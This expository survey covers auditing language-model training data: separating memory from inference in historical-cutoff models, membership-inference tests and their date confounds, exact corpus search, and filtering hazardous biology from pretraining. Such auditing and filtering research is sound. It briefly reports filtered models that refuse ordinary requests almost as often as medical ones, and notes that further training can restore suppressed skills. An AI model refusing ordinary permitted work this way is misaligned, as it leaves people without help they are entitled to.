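To tell memory from inference, an auditor could measure the probability the model assigns to the bare statement of the result before it has done any working. A model that has never read the result should assign 1.75 arcseconds no higher probability than 1.65 or 1.85. If it assigns 1.75 a much higher probability, it has probably seen the number. The auditor could also change one of the premises and ask for a new derivation. A model repeating a textbook will tend to return to the textbook's answer, even when the changed premise leads to a different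 one.

Details that the physics does not determine are the best evidence of a leak. A model could reason its way to an equation, but not to the names, dates and symbols that later physicists chose for it. A single match could be a coincidence, but a model that called its result "general relativity", used the standard modern letters throughout and presented the steps in a modern textbook's order would be very unlikely to have invented all of that. False starts and unfamiliar notation would count somewhat in favour of discovery, though a model could also have read about Einstein's false starts.

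The questioner can also leak information, because someone who knows general relativity will know which of the many puzzles of 1911 to mention. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) argues that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's premises but could not come up with the premises. Advances in AI mathematics may already make the claim about premises look too strong. 张 reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old conjecture and introduced some new abstractions in doing so. Either way, a prompt that supplies the premises leaves the model only the part that Zahavy thinks it can do.

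Michael Hla's experiments with GPT-1900, which Hla calls Machina Mirabilis, show that a partial success can be hard to interpret. Hla wanted a model with a 1900 cutoff to arrive at quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. The prompts described observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and included an elevator thought experiment that had helped lead to general relativity. As 张 tells it, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, usually just imitating the way physicists of the period wrote.

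Even the remark about pulses may have come from the training text. In 1897 the physicist George Stokes proposed that X-rays were a succession of independent pulses, so the model could have applied that idea to ordinary light. The remark could also have come from later text that leaked into the training data. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a model card, reports that the standard base model includes some text from after 1900 and describes a stricter version built without it. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, another version had extra training on physics texts from before 1905.

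Those few years matter because Max Planck proposed in December 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts. The card for *GPT-1905*, a sister model with a later cutoff, lists Planck's early work as part of that model's knowledge. An answer about discrete energy would be much more impressive from a model whose training data stopped in 1899 than from one trained on Planck's work.

Hla also trained a version with rewards for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* reports the model's score on a physics evaluation as 0.58 and mentions a better, later version. If the grader rewards answers for resembling modern physics, this training can steer a model towards a later theory without showing it any later text. Anyone claiming that the model discovered the theory would therefore have to check the rewards as well as the corpus for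 later knowledge.

General recall tests do little to rule out a leak in this case. Even a bound as low as talkie's 0.85% of later events would not exclude a popular book on relativity from 1920, and one such book could be enough. An auditor would have to look for such a book specifically.

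## Testing whether a particular document was in the training data

An auditor who suspects that a model was trained on a particular book, such as a popular account of relativity from 1920, can use a membership test, which is a statistical test of whether a particular document was in a model's training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, proposed such tests to study privacy. One of their datasets came from hospital records, where showing that a model was trained on someone's record would reveal that the person had been a patient.

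Membership tests and recall tests can give different results for the same model. A model could answer questions about the 1919 eclipse because its training data included a newspaper report, even if a particular book about the eclipse was left out. It could also have been trained on the book once and be unable to answer any question about its contents. A membership test is therefore better suited to checking which documents the developers excluded than what the model can recall.

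### Scoring the least likely words

The simplest membership test measures a model's surprise at the whole passage, since training on a passage makes it less surprising. But many words in any passage are easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, therefore designed a test called Min-K% that uses only the least likely tokens. They reasoned that an unseen passage will usually contain a few words that the model finds very improbable, and that a passage from the training data is less likely to. If $M$ is the set of the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities, and $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $x_t$, the score is

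$$\text{Min-K\%}(x)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x_t\in M}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

They set K to 20, so in a passage of ten tokens only the two least likely would count. If a model gives those two probabilities of 0.002 and 0.0005, their logarithms are −6.2 and −7.6, and the score is −6.9. If training on the passage had raised the probabilities to 0.05 and 0.02, the score would be −3.5. With a threshold of −5, the auditor would conclude only in the second case that the passage was in the training data.

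Min-K% tends to mistake unseen text made up of common words for training text, according to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024). Its successor, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) present in *Min-K%++*, compares each token with the alternatives that the model was considering at that point:

$$z_t=\frac{\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

Here $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability over the model's vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. The passage's score is the average of the lowest K% of these values.

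Suppose the actual next word has a probability of 0.001 in each of these two invented cases:

| Text so far | Likeliest word | Other words, 0.001 each | Log-probability of actual word | Mean | Standard deviation | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the United States of" | 0.9 | 100 | −6.9 | −0.8 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| "the new clerk's name was" | 0.1 | 900 | −6.9 | −6.4 | 1.4 | −0.3 |

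Min-K% treats the two words alike. After normalisation, only the first looks unusual, because the model gave a different word a probability close to one. Almost any name would have had a low probability in the second position, so the low value there is little evidence that the passage is new to the model. Normalising requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each position, which developers of closed models generally don't provide.

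### When the test dates the text

To measure how well a membership test works, researchers need some documents they know were in the training data and some they know were not. Few developers publish their training data, so Shi and colleagues used dates. Their test set, WikiMIA, contains 394 Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 and 394 pages created from 2023 onwards. If a model was trained on Wikipedia between those dates, its training data probably included the first group and could not have included the second. Min-K% averaged an AUC of 0.72 on several such models, where random guessing would average 0.5.

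The two groups in WikiMIA differ in date as well as in membership. A model usually assigns low probability to text about events after its cutoff, so a page from 2023 will tend to get a low membership score. A page from 2015 that the developers left out might still get a high score, because the training data covered the same events elsewhere. A test that works well on WikiMIA could therefore be wrong about that page. Date can confound a membership test in much the same way that topic can confound a program that dates text.

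Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how much test results change when the excluded passages are newer than the included ones. They used Pythia, a family of models trained on the Pile, because the Pile's makers had set aside some text from the same sources for testing. On Wikipedia passages from the Pile, Min-K% had an AUC of only 0.517 for the largest model. The best of five tests, which subtracts another model's loss to allow for difficult text, reached 0.579. The researchers then kept the same model and included passages but took the excluded passages from Wikipedia articles created after August 2023. The AUCs rose to 0.719 and 0.796.

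Newer articles share less wording with the training data. More than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the original excluded passages also appeared somewhere in the Pile, compared with 13.9% of those in the later passages. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) independently concluded that Min-K% was distinguishing texts by period rather than by whether they were in the training data.

### Beating the tests without a model

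If date can separate the two groups, a program should be able to do so without using a language model at all. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried this on eight published test sets for models of text or images. Their "blind" methods used only the documents, and on all eight they beat the best published result from a method that consulted the model. The table shows the share of included documents that each method caught at a fixed limit on how many excluded documents it wrongly flagged:

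| Documents compared | Wrongly flagged | Best membership test | Blind method |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA pages, before 2017 and from 2023 | 5% | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Scientific papers, all earlier dates and March 2023 | 1% | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| Scientific papers, February 2023 and March 2023 | 1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| Project Gutenberg books, both groups from 1850–1910 | 1% | 18.8% | 55.1% |

The 94.7% came from a program that only counted words. An even cruder method, which checked whether the latest date mentioned on each page was before 2023, caught 52.3%. *SoK* (2024) trained word-counting programs on the available test sets of this kind, and all of them could separate the two groups. In one case, the most useful words were mostly years.

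Narrowing the gap in dates reduced the problem but did not remove it. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as those from February to contain certain new terms, such as "GPT-4", the name of a model OpenAI released in March.

The Gutenberg result matters most for historical models, because the two groups of books had similar publication dates. They differed in when Project Gutenberg added them to its library. Its standard header changed between those dates, for example by linking to a file ending in ".html" instead of ".htm", and the blind method learned to recognise this. Given only the text of the books, it still identified 16.6% of the included ones. A membership test on two groups of Victorian novels could therefore be detecting when volunteers transcribed them.

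Despite these results, the membership tests may have detected some real signs of training. On a set of book excerpts, Min-K% had an AUC of 0.88 when Shi and colleagues tested GPT-3. Das and colleagues reached 0.914 with a classifier that used only word counts, without access to the model, but its score fell to 0.803 when no author appeared in both the classifier's training and test data. The original Min-K% score doesn't show how much of the method's success, if any, came from detecting signs of training.

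Researchers still use WikiMIA. *Gap-K%* (2026), for example, evaluates a new membership test on it and on a second test set based on the Pile.

### What remains after matching

A better comparison uses the order in which a model is trained on its data. Developers usually shuffle the documents first, so the text used early in training should have the same mix of dates and subjects as the text used later. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took versions of Pythia saved partway through training and compared passages they had already been trained on with passages that came later in the training order. Programs that used only the text had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, as expected if the two groups match. Six membership tests on five sizes of model scored between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was clearly better than guessing.

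In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results on OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. They matched included and excluded documents by wording and, where known, by date and quality. After this matching, the blind control averaged 0.50. Across all stages of training, Min-K% scored 0.66, Min-K%++ scored 0.56, and the best test scored 0.68. For documents from pretraining alone, Min-K% scored only 0.57 and Min-K%++ only 0.51.

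Much of the tests' success in *OLMo-Detect* came from specially written maths problems. The eight most effective tests averaged 0.86 on these and 0.59 on everything else, so a test that can detect a leaked maths exercise may be little use for detecting a leaked newspaper. When the researchers dropped the matching, scores changed by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, one test gained 0.29 and another lost 0.31. A poorly matched comparison can therefore hide real membership as well as falsely suggest it.

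A test that needs much more computation works somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained 128 reference models for each experiment, each on a random half of a collection. About half of the models had therefore seen any given document, and the researchers could check whether the model under test more closely resembled those models or the ones that had not seen it. Because the halves were random, date could not explain the difference between the two groups. When models were trained with one pass through the data and 20 tokens for each weight, the same ratio as talkie's, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 depending on model size.

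Repetition makes documents easier to detect. When Hayes and colleagues trained a small model twice on half the text instead of once on all of it, the membership test's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744. A stray volume that appears once in a historical corpus is therefore among the hardest documents to detect.

### Counting phrases in an open corpus

When the training data is public, an auditor can search for the document directly. Reading trillions of words for every query would be slow, so programs build an index called a suffix array. It lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the phrase, and repeats. With a trillion positions, this takes about 40 steps.

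Arunkumar and colleagues used such an index to check which of 429 policy statements and sets of minutes from the US central bank, released between 2000 and January 2026, were in OLMo-2's main pretraining corpus. The bank repeats whole sentences from one statement to the next, so finding a sentence from a 2023 statement might show only that the corpus contained an earlier one. The researchers therefore searched for up to three 14-word sequences per document that did not appear in any earlier document in the series. This is a strict form of first attestation, which linguists use to date texts.

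They found such sequences for 416 documents. The corpus contained at least one sequence from 68% of the documents released up to 2021, but none from documents released in 2023 or later. The latest document they found in the corpus was the statement of November 2, 2022, about a year before the base model's stated cutoff of December 2023.

This is strong evidence that the bank's text stops early in that corpus. The researchers found 183 of the 189 statements released up to the end of 2022, so they would very likely have found some later ones if the corpus covered 2023 equally well. November 2022 is best understood as the effective cutoff for this one source. The developers' stated cutoff could still be correct, because other sources may run later and the search did not cover later stages of training.

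The researchers also used the counts to check Min-K%. Its scores for the smaller of two OLMo-2 models separated the documents they had found from the others with an AUC of 0.77. Document type could explain much of this separation, because they had found almost all the statements but only 69 of 183 sets of minutes up to 2022, and Min-K% could tell statements from minutes with an AUC of 0.83. When they compared only documents of the same type from the same year, the AUC fell to 0.54. Randomly shuffling the labels produced an AUC at least that high about one time in five.

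Differences in date can even reverse a test's result. Arunkumar and colleagues used the version of ChronoGPT with a 2011 cutoff to compare documents from before and after the cutoff by their average log-probability. The AUC was 0.16, meaning that in 84% of pairs the model gave the later document a higher average log-probability, although that document could not have been in its training data. Arunkumar and colleagues attribute this to changes in the bank's language over the decades.

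### Making a fair comparison

Suppose an auditor suspects that volumes of the House of Representatives' journal from the 1960s got into a corpus that supposedly ends in 1913, as one did with TypewriterLM. The auditor should compare them with documents of the same type and years that the developers could not have used, such as volumes that their source library never scanned. Comparing the suspected volumes with books from 1900 would mostly measure how unfamiliar the 1960s are to the model.

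The included and excluded passages should also have gone through the same scanning and cleaning. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single token in each included passage with a random one, the simplest surprise test detected none of them, even at a threshold that misclassified 10% of excluded passages as included. A single scanning error in the auditor's copy could have a similar effect.

Before using the model, the auditor should train a simple text dater, or any word-count classifier, to tell the two groups apart and test it on held-out documents. If its AUC is clearly above 0.5, the groups differ in some way that a membership test could also detect. The auditor then needs to match the groups better, or at least use this AUC instead of 0.5 as the baseline for the membership test.

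Even a fair test gives weak evidence about a single document. The best membership test on papers from neighbouring months catches 2.5% of included documents and wrongly flags 1% of excluded ones. If 10 of 1,000 suspect volumes were in the training data, a test with those rates would wrongly flag about ten volumes and have only about a one-in-four chance of correctly flagging any.

A group of documents is easier to judge than a single one. With 1,000 passages on each side, Wang and colleagues' AUCs had a standard error of about 0.013, so a score of 0.57 would be more than five standard errors above 0.5. If the passages came from separate documents and the blind control stayed at 0.5, the auditor could reasonably conclude that some of the suspect group was in the training data, but not which documents. Passages from the same volume would be weaker evidence because they are not independent.

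Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, raise a more basic objection to using such tests as proof. The auditor needs to know how often the test would flag the document if the developers had left it out, but cannot retrain a large model without it to find out. Matched documents provide an estimate, but its accuracy depends on how good the match is. They think it is sounder to get the model to reproduce the data, or to test for special text or watermarks that someone placed in the data beforehand. Nobody placed such marks in the House journal, but if a model reproduced a long passage from it word for word, that would be hard to explain unless the model had been trained on the passage.

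### What exact search misses

Exact search is better than any of these tests when the corpus is open, because a match shows the auditor the text itself. But a match does not always mean the corpus contained the whole document. Arunkumar and colleagues note that a central-bank statement might turn up only because a news article quoted it. Such a quotation is still a leak if the auditor is checking whether later information got in, but it could be a false alarm if the auditor is checking whether the corpus contained a particular book.

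A search that finds nothing leaves more room for error. A newspaper could report everything important in a central-bank statement without repeating 14 of its words in a row. A model trained on French text could learn about the Social Security Act from a 1935 French article, and no search for the law's English text would find that article. The auditor can also search for names and dates, but has to think of them first. Luo and colleagues found the passage on Czecho-Slovakia because they knew from the model's answer what to look for.

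Scanning errors are a particular problem in historical corpora. A 14-word sequence has about 80 characters, and one wrong character prevents an exact match. At the 5.74% error rate of the best conventional program that Gardella and colleagues tested, fewer than 1% of 14-word sequences would contain no errors if errors fell at random. Real errors cluster, so more sequences would be error-free, but a search for long phrases could still miss most of a badly scanned book. A three-word phrase of 17 characters would be error-free about 37% of the time. However, short phrases such as "new deal" are more likely to match older text by coincidence.

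## Boundaries around hazardous knowledge

Hazardous text is harder to define than text written after a historical corpus's cutoff date, because much of what could help somebody make a biological weapon also appears in research on vaccines and disease. A developer who wants to exclude hazardous text can't rely on catalogue dates and has to decide which documents are too dangerous to keep.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered its training text

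O'Brien and colleagues trained several models of the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion from a mixture with more scientific papers and more examples of questions and answers. They trained one model on unfiltered text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about hazardous biology.

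They took their definition of "hazardous" from WMDP-Bio, a public test of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by experts. The questions are about subjects related to biological weapons, but the answers are harmless enough to publish. The makers of the test had also collected 24,453 scientific papers on these subjects and 66,360 on general biology. The filter built from these papers has two stages:

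1. A language model read 15,231 of the papers on hazardous subjects and listed scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. After further checks, 6,178 terms remained. A program flagged every document that contained at least two of them.
2. A smaller language model, fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents, read the flagged documents and scored how likely each was to be hazardous. The program removed those above a threshold.

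The first stage flagged 8.42% of the web documents, or roughly 35 million, and 9.36% of the documents in the final mixture. The strong filter removed all of them. The weak filter removed the same web documents but applied the second stage to the flagged documents in the final mixture. The second stage cleared almost half of them, so the weak filter removed only 4.96% of the documents in the mixture.

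On a labelled test set, the list of terms caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Even with the second stage, the filter removed some text unrelated to weapons, including a report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

### What the filtered models could still answer

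A model can do well on a multiple-choice test without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. To find questions with such shortcuts, O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models the answer choices without the questions. The models still scored between 50% and 55%. One of them, Llama 3.3, has a stated cutoff three months before the test's release, so it had probably not memorised the answers. The researchers set aside the 405 questions that all three models answered correctly from the choices alone and called the other 868 robust.

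They also ran a version with the choices hidden. The model saw only the question $q$, and a program calculated how probable it found each of the four answers, allowing for length:

$$\text{chosen answer}=\arg\max_{a}\;\frac{\log p(a\mid q)}{\text{length of }a}$$

This version left out 197 questions that make sense only when the choices are visible, such as those with the option "All of the above". The last column of the table is the average score on four general tests of knowledge, common sense and reading.

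| Model | Shortcut questions | Robust questions | Choices hidden | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 56.8% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 49.1% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

Filtering did little or no harm to general ability. When the answer choices were hidden, both filtered models scored about the same as random guessing. On the robust questions, they still scored nine or ten points above chance. Some of that margin may come from shortcuts that the three other models missed, some from reasoning based on ordinary biology, and some from hazardous text that got past the filter. The scores alone can't show how much each contributed.

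The filter might also have removed multiple-choice practice material, making the models worse at such tests in general. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training the unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice examples, after removing any that the list of terms flagged. Both models gained about two points on the robust questions, so the gap between them remained, which is good evidence that the filtered model really knew less.

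How much less is harder to tell, because the unfiltered model didn't know much either. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score $s$ and the share it knows are related by

$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{4}\quad\Rightarrow\quad k=\frac{s-0.25}{0.75}$$

With the choices hidden, the unfiltered model's score of 36.3% corresponds to answering about 15% of the questions correctly without guessing. The strongly filtered model's 24.4% corresponds to answering none that way. But with 1,076 questions, a model whose true score was 26.6% could score that low by bad luck, and it would answer about 2% correctly without guessing, a seventh of the unfiltered model's share. By the same calculation, the weakly filtered model's share could be as much as about a third of the unfiltered model's.

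The test also favours the filter, because the list of terms came partly from the papers that the experts used to write the questions. The filter was therefore well suited to removing the answers, but hazardous text on other subjects could have stayed in the corpus without affecting the score. Kocur's rule against documents containing "Hitler" had the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues did try to broaden the second stage by training it on papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles.

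In a further test, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about hazardous subjects. Each model answered the questions with and without the abstract in its prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, so they must have understood much of the specialist language. Some other models had gone through circuit breaking, a kind of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. These did badly even when the abstract contained the answer. An auditor could use this difference to help distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one whose developers have suppressed that fact.

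### Comparing a model with an unfiltered twin

The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* serves as a twin, meaning a model with the same design and amount of training whose corpus still includes the excluded text. It is a better control than talkie's "modern twin", which was trained on a completely different collection from talkie's, because the *Deep Ignorance* models differ only in the removed documents and whatever replaced them. If a question is hard or has a shortcut, both models are affected.

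Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe a similar experiment at Anthropic. Their filter also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models on equal numbers of documents, and filtering reduced the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. As a share of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, the reduction is

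$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

Scores for harmless subjects, including ordinary chemistry and biology, did not drop significantly, but two thirds of the advantage on hazardous questions remained. By the same calculation, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the advantage by 42% on the robust questions and by slightly over 100% with the choices hidden. A claim that filtering removed a certain share of a model's hazardous knowledge therefore means little without a description of the test.

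Researchers have also compared twins by their surprise. Let $h_F$ be the filtered model's average surprise at a kind of text and $h_U$ its twin's. The effect of the filter on the excluded subject is then

$$\big[h_F(\text{excluded})-h_U(\text{excluded})\big]-\big[h_F(\text{permitted})-h_U(\text{permitted})\big]$$

The second bracket allows for the possibility that filtering made the model slightly worse at everything.

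Rathi and Radford measured surprise in this way, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights and scored them on medical papers, biology papers and papers on other subjects. To interpret the scores, they calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly. When they removed whole documents from the training data, the largest filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. When they removed only the medical tokens from each document, it did no better than one trained with less than a seven-thousandth. Token filtering catches short medical passages in documents about other subjects, which are like the French phrases that taught GPT-2 some French.

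Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams close to random guessing, so the surprise measurements separated the two filters more clearly than the exams did. But surprise at medical text partly measures familiarity with its wording, and filtering directly affects that familiarity. Rathi and Radford therefore used the exams as a fairer test of ability.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, applied data filtering to models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They trained models of 8 million to 3 billion weights on data with and without viral proteins. At 650 million weights, the broadest filter raised prediction loss on viral proteins by 0.161 nats per amino acid, about a 17% increase in perplexity. Loss on other proteins changed by less than 0.01 nats.

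These averages hide large differences between virus families. In the largest model, one family accounted for about 77.5% of the total effect on viral proteins. An auditor who saw only the average might conclude that the filter worked about equally well on every family.

Both teams found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered twins grows with model size, but filtered models can still improve as they get larger. On one prediction task with viral proteins, Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the models' rankings matched laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. A developer could therefore correctly report that filtering works better at larger sizes and still release a model with more of the unwanted ability than its predecessor.

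The main drawback of an unfiltered twin is that someone has to train it. The compute contract for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000, and its models were small by commercial standards. Only the developer of a leading commercial model could realistically afford to train its twin, and it would then have the kind of model the filter was meant to prevent.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that might avoid some of this expense. During training, it confines knowledge of a sensitive subject to a small part of the model, which the developer can then remove before release. An auditor with access to both versions would have two nearly identical models from one training run. The method also removed the unwanted ability far better than filtering did when only some of the sensitive documents were labeled. This matters because no developer can label every hazardous document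 in a large corpus.

### A date and a subject as boundaries

A reliable title page is enough to tell whether a book was published after 1930, but experts could reasonably disagree about whether a paper on how a virus infects cells is hazardous. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) points out that hazardous and harmless knowledge in such fields share vocabulary, concepts and causal explanations. The choice of boundary can vary even for a harmless subject. When *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested removing biology from Wikipedia, its weak filter took out only articles classed as biology, while its strict filter also took out medicine, chemistry and the environment. An auditor can't say that either filter leaked without knowing which definition the developer had promised to apply.

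An existing classification can sharpen a subject boundary. Maiwald and colleagues used a standard taxonomy to decide which proteins came from viruses. But some proteins from other organisms closely resemble viral ones, so their broadest filter also removed those. Reprints and later introductions create a similar problem for date boundaries, but an auditor can settle those cases by finding out when each text was written.

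A date also provides similar questions on both sides of the boundary, such as those about events before and after 1913 that Luo and colleagues used to test TypewriterLM. A hazardous subject has no matching set of questions outside the boundary. Questions about photosynthesis may be easier than questions about virology, or more common in textbooks, so a model could do worse on virology without any filtering. An unfiltered twin provides a comparison by showing how well the same kind of model answers the same questions after training on the excluded text.

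Inference causes more trouble for a hazard boundary than for a date boundary. Scientific facts, unlike the titles of later laws, depend on one another, so a model that knows enough permitted biology may be able to work out some of what the developer excluded. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of a leak. It still matters to the developer, because dangerous information can do as much harm when a model infers it as when it remembers it.

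Researchers don't yet know how often such inference happens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a filter has approved. Maiwald and colleagues offer some reassuring evidence. When they excluded only some families of viruses, the effect was mostly limited to those families, so the models seem to have learned to predict a family's proteins mainly from examples of that family. But these models only predict missing parts of protein sequences, while a language model that was trained on textbooks and can reason step by step has many more ways to infer what was left out.

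Excluded text is also harder for outsiders to get when the subject is hazardous. An auditor testing talkie can use any newspaper from 1950, but the best documents for testing hazardous knowledge are ones a responsible researcher shouldn't circulate. O'Brien and colleagues withheld their dataset of filtered pretraining text as a precaution, and Maiwald and colleagues withheld both their data and their models. Outside auditors therefore mostly depend on substitutes like WMDP-Bio, and a model that scores low on a substitute may still have the knowledge that worries its developer.

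Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems more effective for excluding broad domains of knowledge than narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a few documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive from almost anything people write.

### Specialist vocabulary and publication dates

Specialist terms are the closest equivalent here to words too recent for a text's claimed date, and developers already use them to filter documents. *Deep Ignorance* uses a list of such terms. Chen and colleagues tried scoring documents by how densely they mention names associated with weapons, but adding this score to their main classifier did not consistently improve the filter.

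A specialist term is much weaker evidence than a late word, since a text that mentions a pathogen may be a hospital leaflet. The list in *Deep Ignorance* includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". A term's subject can also depend on context, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program.

Vocabulary is also a poor guide to a model's knowledge. Rathi and Radford's filtered models still used medical words when asked medical questions, but almost always incorrectly. One answer began with the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. An auditor counting specialist terms could have concluded that the filter had failed, but a doctor reading the answers would have seen that the models had very little medical knowledge. The same count could also miss hazardous knowledge that a model explains in plain words.

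Chen and colleagues also tried using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, to find hazardous documents in the corpus. They adapted one model to hazardous text and flagged the documents it predicted much better than an ordinary model did. This method resembles dating a text by comparing models of two periods. For the final filter, Chen and colleagues instead used a small model trained on labelled examples.

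Their tests of these filters also show why auditors should check a filter on real documents. Giving a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a description of the forbidden content was the most accurate method on their labelled examples. But when they added this method to the main filter as a second step, a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained without filtering. They suspect that the labelled examples, which a language model had written, were too unlike real web pages.

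Publication dates could help in a different way. An auditor could write questions based on specialist papers from shortly before and shortly after the model's cutoff, matching them for subject and difficulty. The score on the later papers would be a memory-free baseline for the subject, showing how far reasoning and shortcuts can take a model. With invented figures, the results might look like this:

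| Model | Papers from before the cutoff | Papers from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered twin | 45% | 34% |
| Filtered, with no leaks | 34% | 34% |
| Filtered, with some leaks | 38% | 34% |

All three models score above 25% on the later papers, so a score of 34% on the earlier ones is not evidence of a leak. In the last row, the extra four points suggest the model had read some of the excluded papers or text about them. With 1,000 questions in each group, the standard error of that difference would be about two points, so the auditor would want more questions before relying on the result.

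This test is only a proposal. O'Brien and colleagues used a date for a narrower purpose. They chose a model whose cutoff predated WMDP-Bio to help find questions with shortcuts. Matching the papers would be difficult because research subjects change quickly. After a pandemic starts, for example, much of virology concentrates on one virus. The twin would help reveal such a shift but couldn't fully correct for it.

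Another untested possibility is to ask a model for arbitrary details it could not infer, such as who wrote an excluded paper and which journal published it. These questions would contain nothing dangerous. A correct answer would show that the model had seen some reference to the paper, though possibly only in the bibliography of a permitted paper.

### What developers say about their filters

Several developers mention filtering training data in the documents they publish with their models, but usually in general terms. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) refers to "considerable safety filtering" of the pretraining data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Anthropic uses similarly broad language about Claude Sonnet 5.5. None of these descriptions identifies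 a subject the model is supposed to know nothing about, so an auditor could not disprove any of them by testing the model.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) is more specific. It reports that OpenAI filtered out "certain harmful data" about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects before training these two open-weight models. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. If 1,000 documents in a dataset explained a fact, halving the dataset would leave about 500, so the model would still encounter the fact, but less often. The word "certain" also makes the claim hard to refute, because a developer could always reply that a leaked document was in a category it never promised to remove.

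A filter can also target something other than weapons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. An auditor who read only that Beam's developers had filtered its data for safety might wrongly assume they had removed hazardous science.

O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' disclosures up to 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what the developers had removed, how much, by what method, or how they had checked the result. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* made a similar criticism a year later. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that the large companies could easily filter this way, "and who knows if they do it". She attributed their secrecy to competition and copyright concerns.

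Some developers of specialised biology models make claims that are easier to test. Maiwald and colleagues note that the training data for the DNA model Evo 2 excludes the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi. An auditor with access to the data could search it for those genomes, and one with access to the model could measure how well it predicts their sequences.

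### Ignorance and refusal

Developers can train a model to refuse questions whether or not they filtered its training data. Rathi and Radford trained filtered and unfiltered models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. Rathi and Radford think the filtered model had learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. It could recognise medicine as a subject but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease.

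The filtering method affected this result. A model trained on data from which whole medical documents had been removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Someone who judged its knowledge by its refusals might have thought it lacked knowledge of many harmless subjects.

An auditor testing for ignorance should therefore use a version of the model without refusal training where possible. O'Brien and colleagues' main tests used models that had not been separately trained as chatbots, and their hidden-choice test used the probabilities of the answers, so a refusal could not hide what a model had learned. Auditors also test how quickly a model gains a skill with further training, because training usually restores a suppressed skill sooner than it teaches a new one.

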